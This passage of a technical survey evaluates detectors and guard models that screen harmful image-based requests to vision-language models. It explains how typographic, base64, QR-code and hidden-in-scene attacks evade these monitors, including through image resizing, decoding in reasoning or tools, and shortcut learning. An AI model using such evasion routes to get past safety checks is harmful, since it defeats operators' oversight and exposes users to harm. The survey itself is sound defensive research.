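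| Parts of a scene | 95.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 89.3 |
| Changes in brightness | 98.3 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 76.4 |

None of the 12 models tested read more than 2.1% of the words formed by parts of a scene. (That score is GPT-4o's in the abstract but LLaVA-1.5-7B's in the results table.) People found the task easy partly because they knew what to look for. Another 114 people, who didn't know about the hidden words, judged 64% to 89% of posts harmful, depending on the type of picture and the device they used.

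Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, and fine-tuning just its early layers worked almost as well. Giving three models a few worked examples in the prompt had little effect. If an encoder fails to pick up a word, the later hidden states don't contain it. Retraining a classifier that reads those states therefore wouldn't help, and either the encoder or the picture has to change.

Labeling a post harmful also doesn't prove that a model has read the hidden word. LLaVA-1.5-13B labeled 38.9% of the scene posts harmful but read the hidden word in only 0.4%. It may have based the label on the visible part of the message, or it may label many harmless posts harmful too.

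### One picture, two messages

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on image size. Each of its 300 pictures contains two ordinary phrases in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people and six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried to read both phrases at two image sizes. The figures are the percentage of phrases read exactly right.

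| | Outlines, 512 × 512 pixels | Shading, 512 × 512 | Outlines, 64 × 64 | Shading, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Models (range) | 80.3–99.7 | 0–1.0 | 0 | 93.7–100 |

At the larger image size, the models read the phrase in the outlines but missed the one in the shading, and at the smaller size they did the opposite. Telling them that there were two phrases and how to look for each barely helped at the larger size. Some models gave a second phrase more often, but it usually had nothing to do with the second phrase in the image.

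Shrinking a picture can therefore reveal one message and erase another. Hua and West recommend that moderation systems shrink images before checking them, but a system that checked only the small version would miss the sharp text here. Checking both sizes would be safer, but it takes more computation and gives the detector two chances to raise a false alarm.

A separate guard model can also fail if it processes images at a different size from the VLM it protects. The guard may read a harmless phrase in the outlines while the VLM reads a harmful one in the shading. A hidden-state detector built on the VLM that answers avoids this mismatch because both use the same processed image.

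### Can a request do harm if the model can't read it?

Some of these misses may be harmless, because a VLM can't carry out a request it can't read. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) includes examples of models that gave safe answers only because they had misread the text in the picture. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, harmful requests typed in base64 almost never succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL.

The argument works best for a hidden-state detector whose backbone also writes the answer, in one pass and without tools. If the backbone can't extract the request, the detector will probably miss it, but the backbone can't act on it either. OMNIGUARD's 0.4% result on base64 pictures might be harmless in a service that ran only Molmo-7B. It would be more worrying if an operator used OMNIGUARD on Molmo to screen requests for a stronger model, because capable language models can follow requests in base64 and other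 ciphers. Verma and colleagues included ciphers in their tests for this reason.

The argument can fail for reasoning models even when one model does everything. Suppose the wine-stain question arrives as a picture of base64, and the detector runs just before the VLM writes its first word. At that point, the hidden states may represent the characters, and perhaps the fact that they are base64, but not the question. The VLM then decodes the whole question into plain English in its reasoning, but a detector that runs only once, at the start, cannot use that text.

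Decoding tools create the same problem. If a VLM can run code, it can pass a QR code to a standard program and get the exact text back. The VLM never needs to understand the squares itself, so its hidden states for the picture may contain no trace of the request. The operator would need to screen the decoded text as a new input. None of these studies tested a detector on a VLM that decoded pictures through reasoning or tools, so it isn't clear how many harmful requests detectors would miss.

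A model's ability to read words in images can also change over time. Fine-tuning took Qwen2.5-VL-7B from almost never reading words formed by elements of a scene to reading most of them, and an ordinary model update or a new image-size setting could have a similar effect. If nobody retests the detector, its failure to catch such words may become a problem once the model can read them.

A message can do harm even when a VLM doesn't understand it. On a social media site moderated by a VLM, a hidden insult or threat is intended for people, and the post reaches them because the moderator fails to read it.

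Operators of a VLM that answers requests can check whether a detector's miss matters by sending the VLM harmless questions in the same form, with its usual image size, reasoning and tools. If it can explain how to remove wine from a wool jumper when the question is a picture of base64, it could probably read a harmful request in that form too, so the detector's misses on such pictures should count as real.

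## How should a detector's transfer be measured?

HiddenDetect, which scores how closely a VLM's hidden states match refusal words, reached an AUROC of 0.997 on one image benchmark. In another study, it caught about 6% of attacks delivered as images. Both results can be right because the studies used different data, thresholds and measures.

### What each test holds out

Researchers measure transfer by fitting a detector to one dataset and testing it on another that differs in a known way. Five designs are common.

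| Design | What is new in the test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual examples | The detector works on more data of the same kind |
| Held-out source | The dataset | It doesn't rely on quirks of the training datasets |
| Held-out attack type | The way a request is framed or disguised | It can catch that attack without having had examples of it |
| Held-out modality | The form of the input | What it learned about harm carries over to that form |
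| Held-out backbone | The VLM | The method, or some of its settings, also works on that VLM |

A random split reveals the least about transfer. In Fomin's study of text detectors, AUROC was clearly lower when Fomin held out whole datasets.

A dataset that wasn't used in training may still contain attacks like those in the training data. Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on pictures from FigStep, which was not one of SALLIE's training sources. But the training data included 6,000 visual attacks from JailBreakV-28K, which includes FigStep-style pictures, so the detector may have been trained on similar examples.

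Results also need to be broken down by source. Another part of the same test used 140 pictures of text in a layout absent from the training data. With Phi-3.5 as the backbone, SALLIE flagged all 140. With Gemma-3 it flagged none, although it caught 99% of the attacks from another held-out source. Its overall recall on images with Gemma-3 was 71%, and a reader could not tell from that figure alone that it missed one source completely.

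Hua and colleagues trained their detector, KCD, on two of the three attack types in JailBreakV-28K and tested it on a set that included the third, FigStep. KCD compares an input's hidden state with those of known harmful and benign examples, and flags the input if it is closer to the harmful ones. FigStep supplied only 150 of the 900 harmful test examples. A detector that missed all 150 but caught the rest would still have a recall of 83%, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on the held-out attack.

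Holding out a modality is the most direct test of a modality shift. Zou and colleagues did this by testing text-trained classifiers on requests with images. A strict version also chooses the layers and threshold without using data from the new modality. HiddenDetect's own tests don't meet that standard, because its developers chose the layers using a few examples that included typographic images.

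Researchers usually have to refit part of a hidden-state detector to test it on a held-out backbone. Azov and colleagues, for example, left Gemma-4-E2B out of their search for settings but built new reference examples from its hidden states. Success in such a test shows that the settings carry over, but not that a fitted classifier would.

### HiddenDetect in three studies

All three studies below ran HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, and two of them also tried other VLMs.

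| Study and test data | Backbone | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, average of four benchmarks | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC | 0.922 |
| Same | CogVLM | AUROC | 0.903 |
| Same | Qwen-VL | AUROC | 0.826 |
| Jiang and colleagues, typographic images | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC | 0.846 |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed text and images | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC | 0.901 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-VL | AUROC | 0.799 |
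| Same | InternVL3 | AUROC | 0.759 |
| Hua and colleagues, typographic images | LLaVA-1.6 | AUROC | 0.577 |
| Azov and colleagues, text | LLaVA-1.6 | F1 | 0.65 |
| Azov and colleagues, images | LLaVA-1.6 | F1 | 0.11 |

Some of the spread comes from the backbone. Hua and colleagues used the same test data for all three VLMs, and AUROC still ranged from 0.759 to 0.901.

The choice of benign examples also affects a detector's score. In their main test, Jiang and colleagues compared harmful typed requests from FigStep with 300 harmless typed ones and got an AUROC of 0.976. In a second test, they compared the harmful requests with MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about pictures, and got 0.925. They also added up the layer scores slightly differently in the second test. That probably explains some of the drop, because results on two image benchmarks fell by about 0.02 even though both tests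 compared them with MM-Vet.

The two results for typographic images are harder to reconcile. Both studies compared FigStep-style pictures with benign examples from a version of MM-Vet, but one got 0.846 and the other 0.577. Hua and colleagues had only about 103 benign examples in this test, which could shift the result by perhaps 0.06 in either direction, far less than the gap of 0.27. The harmful pictures may have come from different collections. Small code differences could also matter, because HiddenDetect uses only the hidden state at the last position, which a change in the prompt template can alter.

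This second test may also be too easy for some detectors. In the same set-up, Hua and colleagues fitted a very simple detector to benign examples alone and scored each input by its distance from them. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.994. When all the benign data comes from one source, a detector can do well by recognising that source, so they added benign data from unseen sources to their later tests.

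HiddenDetect's F1 of 0.11 depends heavily on the threshold. Azov and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on at most 0.1% of their 1,000 benign validation images. That is only one image, so the one or two highest-scoring images effectively determined the threshold. On the test data, HiddenDetect flagged none of the 460 benign images, but it missed all 200 FigStep attacks and about 94% of the visual attacks overall.

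A detector can have a fairly good AUROC and still produce a result like that. If the scores of benign and harmful inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.846 would catch 56% of harmful inputs at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 5% at a rate of 0.1%. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported AUROC along with recall at several false positive rates.

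The task had also changed. Of the 646 visual attacks in Azov and colleagues' test, 446 were prompt injections, which are meant to override an application's instructions. Such an attack may not contain a request the VLM would refuse, so a detector based on refusal words is poorly suited to it. On typed inputs, HiddenDetect caught 83% of the requests for harmful help but only 1% to 2% of the injections in two of the three groups. The change of task doesn't explain the FigStep misses, though, because those pictures do contain requests for harmful help.

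Azov and colleagues set KCD's threshold in the same way, but with Phi-3.5 it still wrongly flagged an average of 32% of the benign text in the test over three training runs. Changing only the random seed can also change the result a lot. With Gemma-3, KCD's overall F1 was 0.88, 0.89 and 0.65 for three different seeds.

### When harmful requests are rare

In Hua and colleagues' test with LLaVA, the best version of KCD had a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 10%. About half of the test inputs were harmful, so roughly nine in ten flags were correct. Harmful requests are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use, so a smaller share of flags would be correct even if both rates stayed the same.

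If a share π of requests is harmful, recall is R and the false positive rate is F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The detector flags 940 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 99,900 of the 999,000 benign ones. Only 940 of its 100,840 flags (0.9%) are correct. An operator who blocked every flagged request would turn away about 106 harmless requests for each harmful one. The detector might still be useful as a fast first stage that sends flagged requests to a slower check.

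For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, so Azov and colleagues' limit of 0.1% is less extreme than it looks.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic is mostly benign, and suggest that operators could limit the false positive rate to, for example, 1%. They argue that recall would stay high because their best AUROC is close to 0.99. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.986 gives a recall of 78% at a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, recall falls to 51%, so even a detector that ranks inputs very well could miss about half of the attacks.

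Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on about 3,000 benign images without a single false alarm. HiddenDetect had no false alarms on 460 images, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.8%.

### Omni-UBench and the false alarms it exposes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, combined 183,977 samples from 37 sources, covering text, images, audio, video and mixtures of them. About 22% are benign, and more than half are jailbreaks, in 22 varieties. The benchmark has separate parts for plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary benign requests. Two further parts look for false alarms with particular causes:

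- The over-sensitivity part pairs harmless pictures, recordings and videos with typed instructions that often accompany jailbreaks. Nothing in the combination is harmful.
- The blank-input part replaces harmful content with something empty, such as a white picture or a silent recording.

The benchmark lists OMNIGUARD, the hidden-state detector from Verma and colleagues, under its later name, MultiGuard. OmniGuard-7B is an unrelated guard model that reasons before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 are general models that the researchers asked for a safety verdict. An asterisk marks a model that the researchers trained as a guard themselves. Each figure is the percentage of inputs flagged, so higher is better in the first column and worse in the others.

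| Model | FigStep attacks | Benign pictures, ordinary questions | Benign pictures, jailbreak-style instructions | Blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 100 | 0 | 84 | 79 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal* | 100 | 0 | 83 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B* | 97 | 0 | 47 | 49 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95 | 21 | 74 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

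The second and third columns both use pictures from the MME benchmark and differ mainly in the typed text. OMNIGUARD flagged almost none of these pictures when they were paired with ordinary questions, but 84% when they were paired with jailbreak-style instructions. FigStep attacks also come with such instructions, so OMNIGUARD's perfect recall on FigStep may be due more to the typed text than to the words in the picture.

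This partly fills the gap in Verma and colleagues' image results, which included no false positive rate. However, this benchmark's version of the detector may differ from theirs. It caught every attack in the MML collection, while the original missed nearly all of MML's base64 pictures. The perfect score could also be because the detector reacted to the typed instruction and didn't need to decode the picture.

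Detection also varied with the type of input. Averaged over the models, recall was 86% for text, 89% for images, 90% for audio, 42% for video alone and 76% for video with typed text. These groups may contain different requests, so modality alone may not explain the differences. Recall was also low for requests that were harmful only in combination with a harmless-looking picture, averaging 39% on one benchmark.

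Wang and colleagues trained their own guards on the benchmark's text, images and audio, and held out video. They kept separate examples for testing. The training raised recall on harmful videos from 13% to 46% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 15% to 51% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, so some of what the models learned appears to carry over to video.

For videos with typed text, MiniCPM's recall rose even more, from 43% to 93%. But it also flagged 74% of harmless videos with jailbreak-style instructions, up from 12%, while its false alarm rate on ordinary videos stayed at 1% to 2%. Much of the apparent transfer to video may therefore come from recognising the typed instruction. A test with only ordinary benign videos would not have revealed this.

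MiMo-V2.5 had the highest score on the researchers' combined measure, 91.9, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.6 and OmniGuard-7B with 86.0. The score is the geometric mean of three figures, which measure how well a guard catches harm, lets ordinary requests through and avoids the two special kinds of false alarm. It penalises a guard that does very badly on any one of these, but an operator would still need the separate figures. OmniGuard-7B, for example, ranks third despite missing 23% of FigStep attacks.

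### Separating the guard's blocks from the model's refusals

Many studies report how often a whole system gives a harmful answer. A low rate may be due to the guard or to the VLM's own safety training. To separate the two, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's blocks by looking for its fixed refusal message, as *Blind, Not Weak* did. They then counted the VLM's refusals among the remaining requests.

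They tested WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

| What WildGuard received | Guard's blocks | VLM's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a neutral typed line, with the request in a picture | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

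The last condition can't occur in a real service, where an attacker sends only the encoded version, but it can easily occur in an evaluation because benchmark files often store the original request next to the encoded one. Giving a defence the original request can make it look much better than it is. For ECSO, the method that answers again from a caption, the largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points when its checks received the original request. When they received what the attacker had sent, the benefit dropped to 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

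Whole-system figures can also look good when a detector fails to transfer at all. When the requests were in pictures and the VLM was InternVL3, the system refused all 100 with a multimodal guard and 91 with a text-only guard. The multimodal guard was responsible for 99 of those refusals and the text-only guard for none. The difference was obvious with Pixtral-12B, which refuses less often by itself. Attacks in pictures succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard.

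A guard can account for most refusals without preventing any additional harm. Suppose a VLM would refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests by itself, and a new guard blocks 50 of those 60 and nothing else. The guard's share of refusals is 83%, but the same 40 requests still get through. A study should therefore also test the VLM without the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did this and found that WildGuard lowered the success rate of encoded attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it received what an attacker would send.

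### Matching typed and image versions

Researchers need the same requests in both forms to isolate a modality shift. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that converts text datasets automatically. The tool finds the words that make a request harmful, moves them into a picture and leaves references to them in the typed text. For the wine-stain question, the picture might contain "red wine stain" and "wool jumper", while the rest of the question would stay typed. The tool first summarises requests longer than 200 characters, because many open VLMs have trouble reading a lot of text in a picture.

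A person checked 80 converted requests and found that in 25% of them the tool had left at least one important harmful word or phrase in the typed text. A text-only guard might catch those requests without using the picture, and the test would then overstate how well the guard transfers. Summarising a long request also changes its wording, so a fair typed version would be the summary, not the original.

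Downer and colleagues used the tool to test four open VLMs, not detectors. The models refused harmful requests less often after conversion, especially medical requests. They also understood the converted prompts less well. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary harmless questions, they understood typed text nearly perfectly but did noticeably worse when the key words were in a picture.

Downer and colleagues' measure of understanding has a weakness, because it counts every refusal as a sign that the model understood. Refusals are detected by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable", which a model might also use when it can't read the picture. Harmless requests are a better check, since a model has little reason to refuse them. The LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5 models in the study are also old, and the researchers expected stronger models to cope better with the format.

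Harmless requests converted into pictures are also useful for testing detectors, because they have the same layout as the harmful ones. Researchers could fit a detector and set its threshold on typed requests, then run it unchanged on pictures of both harmful and harmless requests. Comparing AUROC with the false positive rate would show whether the detector only needs a new threshold.

With matched versions of each harmful request, researchers could also apply the best-of-suite measure to a detector alone by counting the requests that get past it in at least one version.

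## Does the detector recognise harm, or only an unfamiliar image?

If every harmful example in a test is a picture of writing and every harmless one is a photograph, a detector could get a perfect score by noticing lettering. It would then flag the wine-stain question if someone sent it as a picture of text. This is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a cue that correlates with the label in its data but has little to do with what the label means.

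Many tests of VLM detectors come close to this arrangement, taking harmful images from FigStep and harmless ones from MM-Vet. Some MM-Vet images also contain text, so a detector couldn't separate the two sets perfectly by checking for text alone, but it might by checking for a few lines of text on a plain background.

### Shortcuts in typed text

The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from typed prompts, where researchers can change a request's meaning while keeping its form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer hidden states of several language models. On new examples from the same datasets, the classifiers were right more than 98% of the time. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was right more than 95% of the time on most of those datasets.

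The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier still flagged 79% of these harmless versions of AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them so that they no longer sounded like AdvBench, the classifier flagged only 4%, so it had apparently learned how AdvBench prompts are phrased.

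A classifier that relies on phrasing can also miss real harm. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma-3-27B's hidden states, using harmful prompts from a single dataset, and it caught none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Typographic images add more cues that a classifier could rely on instead of harm, such as the font, background, layout and the typed instruction that comes with the picture.

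A detector can also take a shortcut by picking up on whether the backbone was trained on an example. The benign examples that Wei and colleagues used with LLaVA-1.5-7B came from LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a standard dataset for fine-tuning LLaVA. The near-perfect separation they found may therefore be partly due to the model's earlier training on those examples.

### Learning from harmless examples alone

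One-class detection uses only harmless examples for training and flags any input that differs too much from them. This is attractive because harmful data is scarce and goes out of date quickly. An operator doesn't have to predict the next attack as long as it looks unusual, but the detector can also flag harmless inputs that look unusual.

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, describe a detector of this kind. It works as follows:

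1. GPT-4o turns written safety policies into a bank of short unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm. Those for privacy include "data breaches" and "phishing attempts".
2. CLIP, a separate model that produces comparable vectors for pictures and text, encodes the concepts and the user's input.
3. JailDAM computes how similar the picture and the text are to each concept, and converts the similarities to shares that add up to 1.
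4. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, processes these shares. It has trained only on harmless inputs.
5. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold, JailDAM flags the input.

JailDAM measures how similar an input is to a set of harm-related concepts and flags the input when its pattern of similarities differs from the patterns in the harmless training data. It therefore doesn't test for harm directly. An input can closely resemble "phishing attempts" and still pass if the autoencoder reconstructs its pattern of similarities well.

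JailDAM also updates its bank of unsafe concepts during use, replacing rarely used concepts with vectors from new inputs. Nian and colleagues report that updating raised AUROC on FigStep from 0.838 to 0.945. But these inputs are unlabelled, so the system could presumably add a vector from a harmless, unusual picture to the bank.

Because JailDAM uses CLIP, it needs no access to the VLM's hidden states and can protect a closed model. Training took about 15 minutes. In the main results, JailDAM's AUROC was 0.961 on FigStep and 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench. All the harmless test examples came from MM-Vet.

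Hua and colleagues tested how JailDAM handles harmless inputs from datasets it was not trained on. They trained it on 80% of MM-Vet, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench. Without retraining it, they then added two harmless datasets to the test, one of questions about medical images and one of typed instructions without pictures.

| | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet only | Medical images and typed instructions added |
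|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall | 0.976 | 0.945 |

The medical images caused most of the problems. The harmless questions about them had an average reconstruction error of 0.166, compared with 0.099 for the held-out MM-Vet examples and 0.158 for the harmful inputs, so on average they scored as more suspicious than the attacks.

The drop in AUROC is better evidence than the drop in precision, because precision depends on the share of harmless inputs in the test. Recall also changed even though the model was the same, so the two tests probably used different thresholds.

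### Teaching the detector which differences matter

*SelfGuard* also trains a detector without real attacks, but its training examples give some indication of which differences should raise the score. It turns harmless image-question pairs into imitation attacks by mismatching the picture and the question, inserting a harmful concept, or adding a template like those used in jailbreaks. The detector is trained to score these higher and to keep scores low for harmless variations, such as cropped pictures and paraphrased questions.

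To test for false alarms, the researchers changed harmless MM-Vet questions by adding instruction-style openings, making them longer or requiring several steps of reasoning. JailDAM wrongly flagged 34.9% of the resulting inputs, the two versions of HiddenDetect flagged 26.6% and 29.8%, and SelfGuard had the lowest rate at 20.2%. These changes affected only the typed text.

SelfGuard's training could also encourage the lettering shortcut, in which the detector treats added lettering as a sign of an attack, whatever the words mean. Inserting a harmful concept puts a word or phrase on the picture, and adding a template can put a harmless phrase there. The harmless variations crop the picture but add no writing.

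### Comparing an input with both classes

Hua and colleagues' method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), uses harmful examples as well as harmless ones. It measures whether an input is closer to the harmful or the harmless group, instead of only how far it is from the harmless group. Its two versions, KCD and MCD, both use the VLM's hidden state at the last position.

The first step is to choose a layer. Hua and colleagues use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of typed prompts with nearly identical wording, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site, and the harmful one asks how to snipe a person there. Topic and style barely differ within a pair, so a layer that separates the two groups is more likely to represent harm. They average three measures of separation, after putting them on a common scale:

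- the width of the gap around the best straight boundary between the groups
- the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a prompt's average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the other group
- the distance between the centres of the groups, divided by the average spread within them

The best layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The careful pairing may not be essential. With unpaired prompts from two ordinary datasets, the best layers in LLaVA were 17, 19 and 20.

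Next, a small neural network compresses the hidden state, from 4,096 numbers in LLaVA to 256. This learned projection trains on 2,000 labelled examples to minimise

L = α L_dataset + β L_sep

L_sep = max(0, m − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖)

L_dataset = Σ_same ‖z_i − z_j‖ + Σ_different max(0, m_d − ‖z_i − z_j‖)

Here z_i is the compressed vector for example i, and each μ is the centre of a class. L_sep pushes the two centres apart until their distance reaches m. L_dataset pulls together examples from the same dataset and pushes examples from different datasets at least m_d apart. Hua and colleagues set β to five times α.

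L_dataset trains the network to encode where an example came from, which is surprising given the risk of shortcuts. Fomin showed that hidden states already contain this information and that a classifier can wrongly rely on it. Hua and colleagues use the term to preserve the differences between kinds of harmless input. Without it, MCD's AUROC on their test dropped from 0.988 to 0.924, but the term might not help with harmless pictures of text.

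MCD then measures how far the compressed vector is from each training dataset. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much a dataset varies in each direction:

D(z, d) = √((z − μ_d)ᵀ Σ_d⁻¹ (z − μ_d))

Here μ_d is the centre of dataset d and Σ_d is its covariance matrix, which describes its spread. Suppose a dataset has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another. A point 3 units from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 along the wide axis and 3 along the narrow one. The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

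s_MCD = min_benign D(z, d) − min_malicious D(z, d)

KCD compares the input with individual training examples. It scales every vector to length 1, then finds the 50th-nearest benign example and the 50th-nearest malicious one:

s_KCD = ‖z − z_benign(50)‖ − ‖z − z_malicious(50)‖

Using the 50th-nearest example reduces the effect of a few unusual examples. For both versions, a higher score means the input is relatively closer to harmful examples.

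Hua and colleagues justify this design with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio, p(z | malicious) / p(z | benign), gives the highest recall for a given false positive rate. A one-class detector estimates only the denominator. However, the guarantee applies only to the distributions in the ratio, and a new kind of attack comes from a different distribution.

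MCD's score also only roughly approximates the likelihood ratio. If the data are Gaussian with equal spreads, the ratio depends on the difference between the squared distances. An input with a benign distance of 5 and a malicious distance of 4 has an MCD score of 1, while one with distances of 2 and 0.5 has a score of 1.5. Their differences in squared distance are 9 and 3.75, so the first input has the higher likelihood ratio despite its lower MCD score.

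### An unfamiliar input under both rules

Suppose each compressed vector has two numbers. Harmless training examples centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (8, 0), with a spread of 1 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance. The one-class rule flags anything more than 3 units from the harmless centre. The contrastive rule flags anything with a score above 0, which means it is closer to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. The positions in this table are invented.

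| Input | Position | Distance to harmless centre | Distance to harmful centre | One-class rule | Contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an ordinary photo | (1, 0) | 1 | 7 | Pass | Pass (−6) |
| Familiar kind of attack | (9, 0) | 9 | 1 | Flag | Flag (8) |
| Harmless question about an X-ray | (0, 6) | 6 | 10 | Flag | Pass (−4) |
| Wine-stain question drawn as a picture | (8, 6) | 10 | 6 | Flag | Flag (4) |

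The X-ray question is far from both centres. The one-class rule flags it because it is unfamiliar, but the contrastive rule passes it because it is further from the harmful examples than from the harmless ones. Flagging it is the kind of mistake that JailDAM made with medical images and that RCS is meant to avoid.

The contrastive rule can fail on inputs like the wine-stain picture. If the harmful training examples include pictures of text and the harmless ones don't, a harmless picture of text may end up closer to the harmful side because the rule is again treating lettering as a sign of harm.

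The contrastive rule can also miss new attacks. It would pass a harmful request at (0, 6) that the one-class rule would flag. Hua and colleagues found a similar failure with attacks that build up to a harmful request over several messages. The detector's accuracy on these attacks was 11.2% when it had no examples of them, but a few examples raised it sharply.

### The test with a held-out attack

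In their main test, Hua and colleagues held out FigStep and mixed typed inputs with pictures. They ran KCD and MCD 20 times with different random seeds. The table gives the averages for the layer with the highest AUROC of the three they selected for each backbone. Choosing the layer this way may slightly inflate the results.

| Detector | Source of vectors | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
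|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The two JailDAM rows are the best evidence for the contrastive idea itself. For the second row, Hua and colleagues trained another autoencoder on harmful examples and scored each input by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. AUROC improved a lot, but the false positive rate fell by less than 3 percentage points. At the thresholds they used, the comparison mostly helped JailDAM catch more attacks.

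The false positive rates of KCD and MCD also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. KCD's best run on LLaVA had a rate of only 1.7%. Hua and colleagues think the variation comes from the learned projection, which has about a million weights but is trained on only 2,000 examples. An operator who trained a detector only once could get one much better or worse than the average.

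### Could lettering explain these results?

The 1,000 harmless test inputs are 550 typed prompts and 450 photographs with questions from VizWiz, a dataset of pictures taken by blind people. Some of the photographs contain writing, such as a blurry CAPTCHA, but none of the harmless inputs is a request drawn as a picture. The 150 FigStep pictures are requests of this kind, and all of them are harmful, so a detector could flag every one for its appearance without raising its false positive rate.

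The detector may even have learned this shortcut from its training data. The harmful examples include query-related pictures from JailBreakV-28K, some of whose pictures show only text. The only harmless training images are 218 from MM-Vet. Pictures of writing may therefore have appeared in training mainly as attacks, even though FigStep itself did not.

Text in the images can't explain the whole result, though. Of the 900 harmful test inputs, 550 are typed, so a detector that recognised only pictures of text would miss most of the attacks. The harmless typed prompts also include XSTest questions that use alarming words.

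Hua and colleagues also tested detectors on vectors from FLAVA, a general model of pictures and text that is separate from the VLM. In the simpler test, with MM-Vet as the only harmless dataset, a one-class detector on these vectors reached an AUROC of 0.977. In the mixed test, a logistic regression classifier on them reached only 0.617. The classifiers differ, so the drop isn't a precise measure of difficulty. But it suggests that the simpler test requires little information about harm, and that the VLM's hidden states give RCS useful information beyond appearance that FLAVA's vectors don't provide.

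Having harmful reference examples also doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate when the harmless prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector for text-only models. MTK ranks a prompt's nearest harmless and harmful reference examples at each layer, much as KCD compares neighbours at one layer. They set the threshold so that MTK flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that threshold, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

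### What harmless text in the same style would show

A direct control would keep the font, background and layout of the harmful pictures and change only the request, to a harmless one. The invented figures below show why this control matters.

| What the detector responds to | Harmful text in a picture | Photographs | Harmless text in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 95% flagged | 2% flagged | 95% flagged |
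| Harmful requests | 95% flagged | 2% flagged | 5% flagged |

A test with only harmful typographic images and harmless photographs would give the same score to a detector that recognises harm and one that recognises only unfamiliar images. Adding harmless typographic images would tell them apart.

The wine-stain question would be too easy as the only control, because a detector that reacts to alarming words would still pass it. A harder test is a harmless question that contains an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest contains questions of this kind, and the text classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts. Rendering those prompts as images in the style of FigStep would show whether a detector reacts to lettering or alarming words instead of harm.

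Harmful and harmless pictures should also come with matching typed instructions, since OMNIGUARD's false alarms in *Omni-UBench* seemed to depend on the instruction. If harmful pictures come with an instruction to fill in a numbered list and harmless ones with "What does this say?", a detector could succeed by recognising the instruction.

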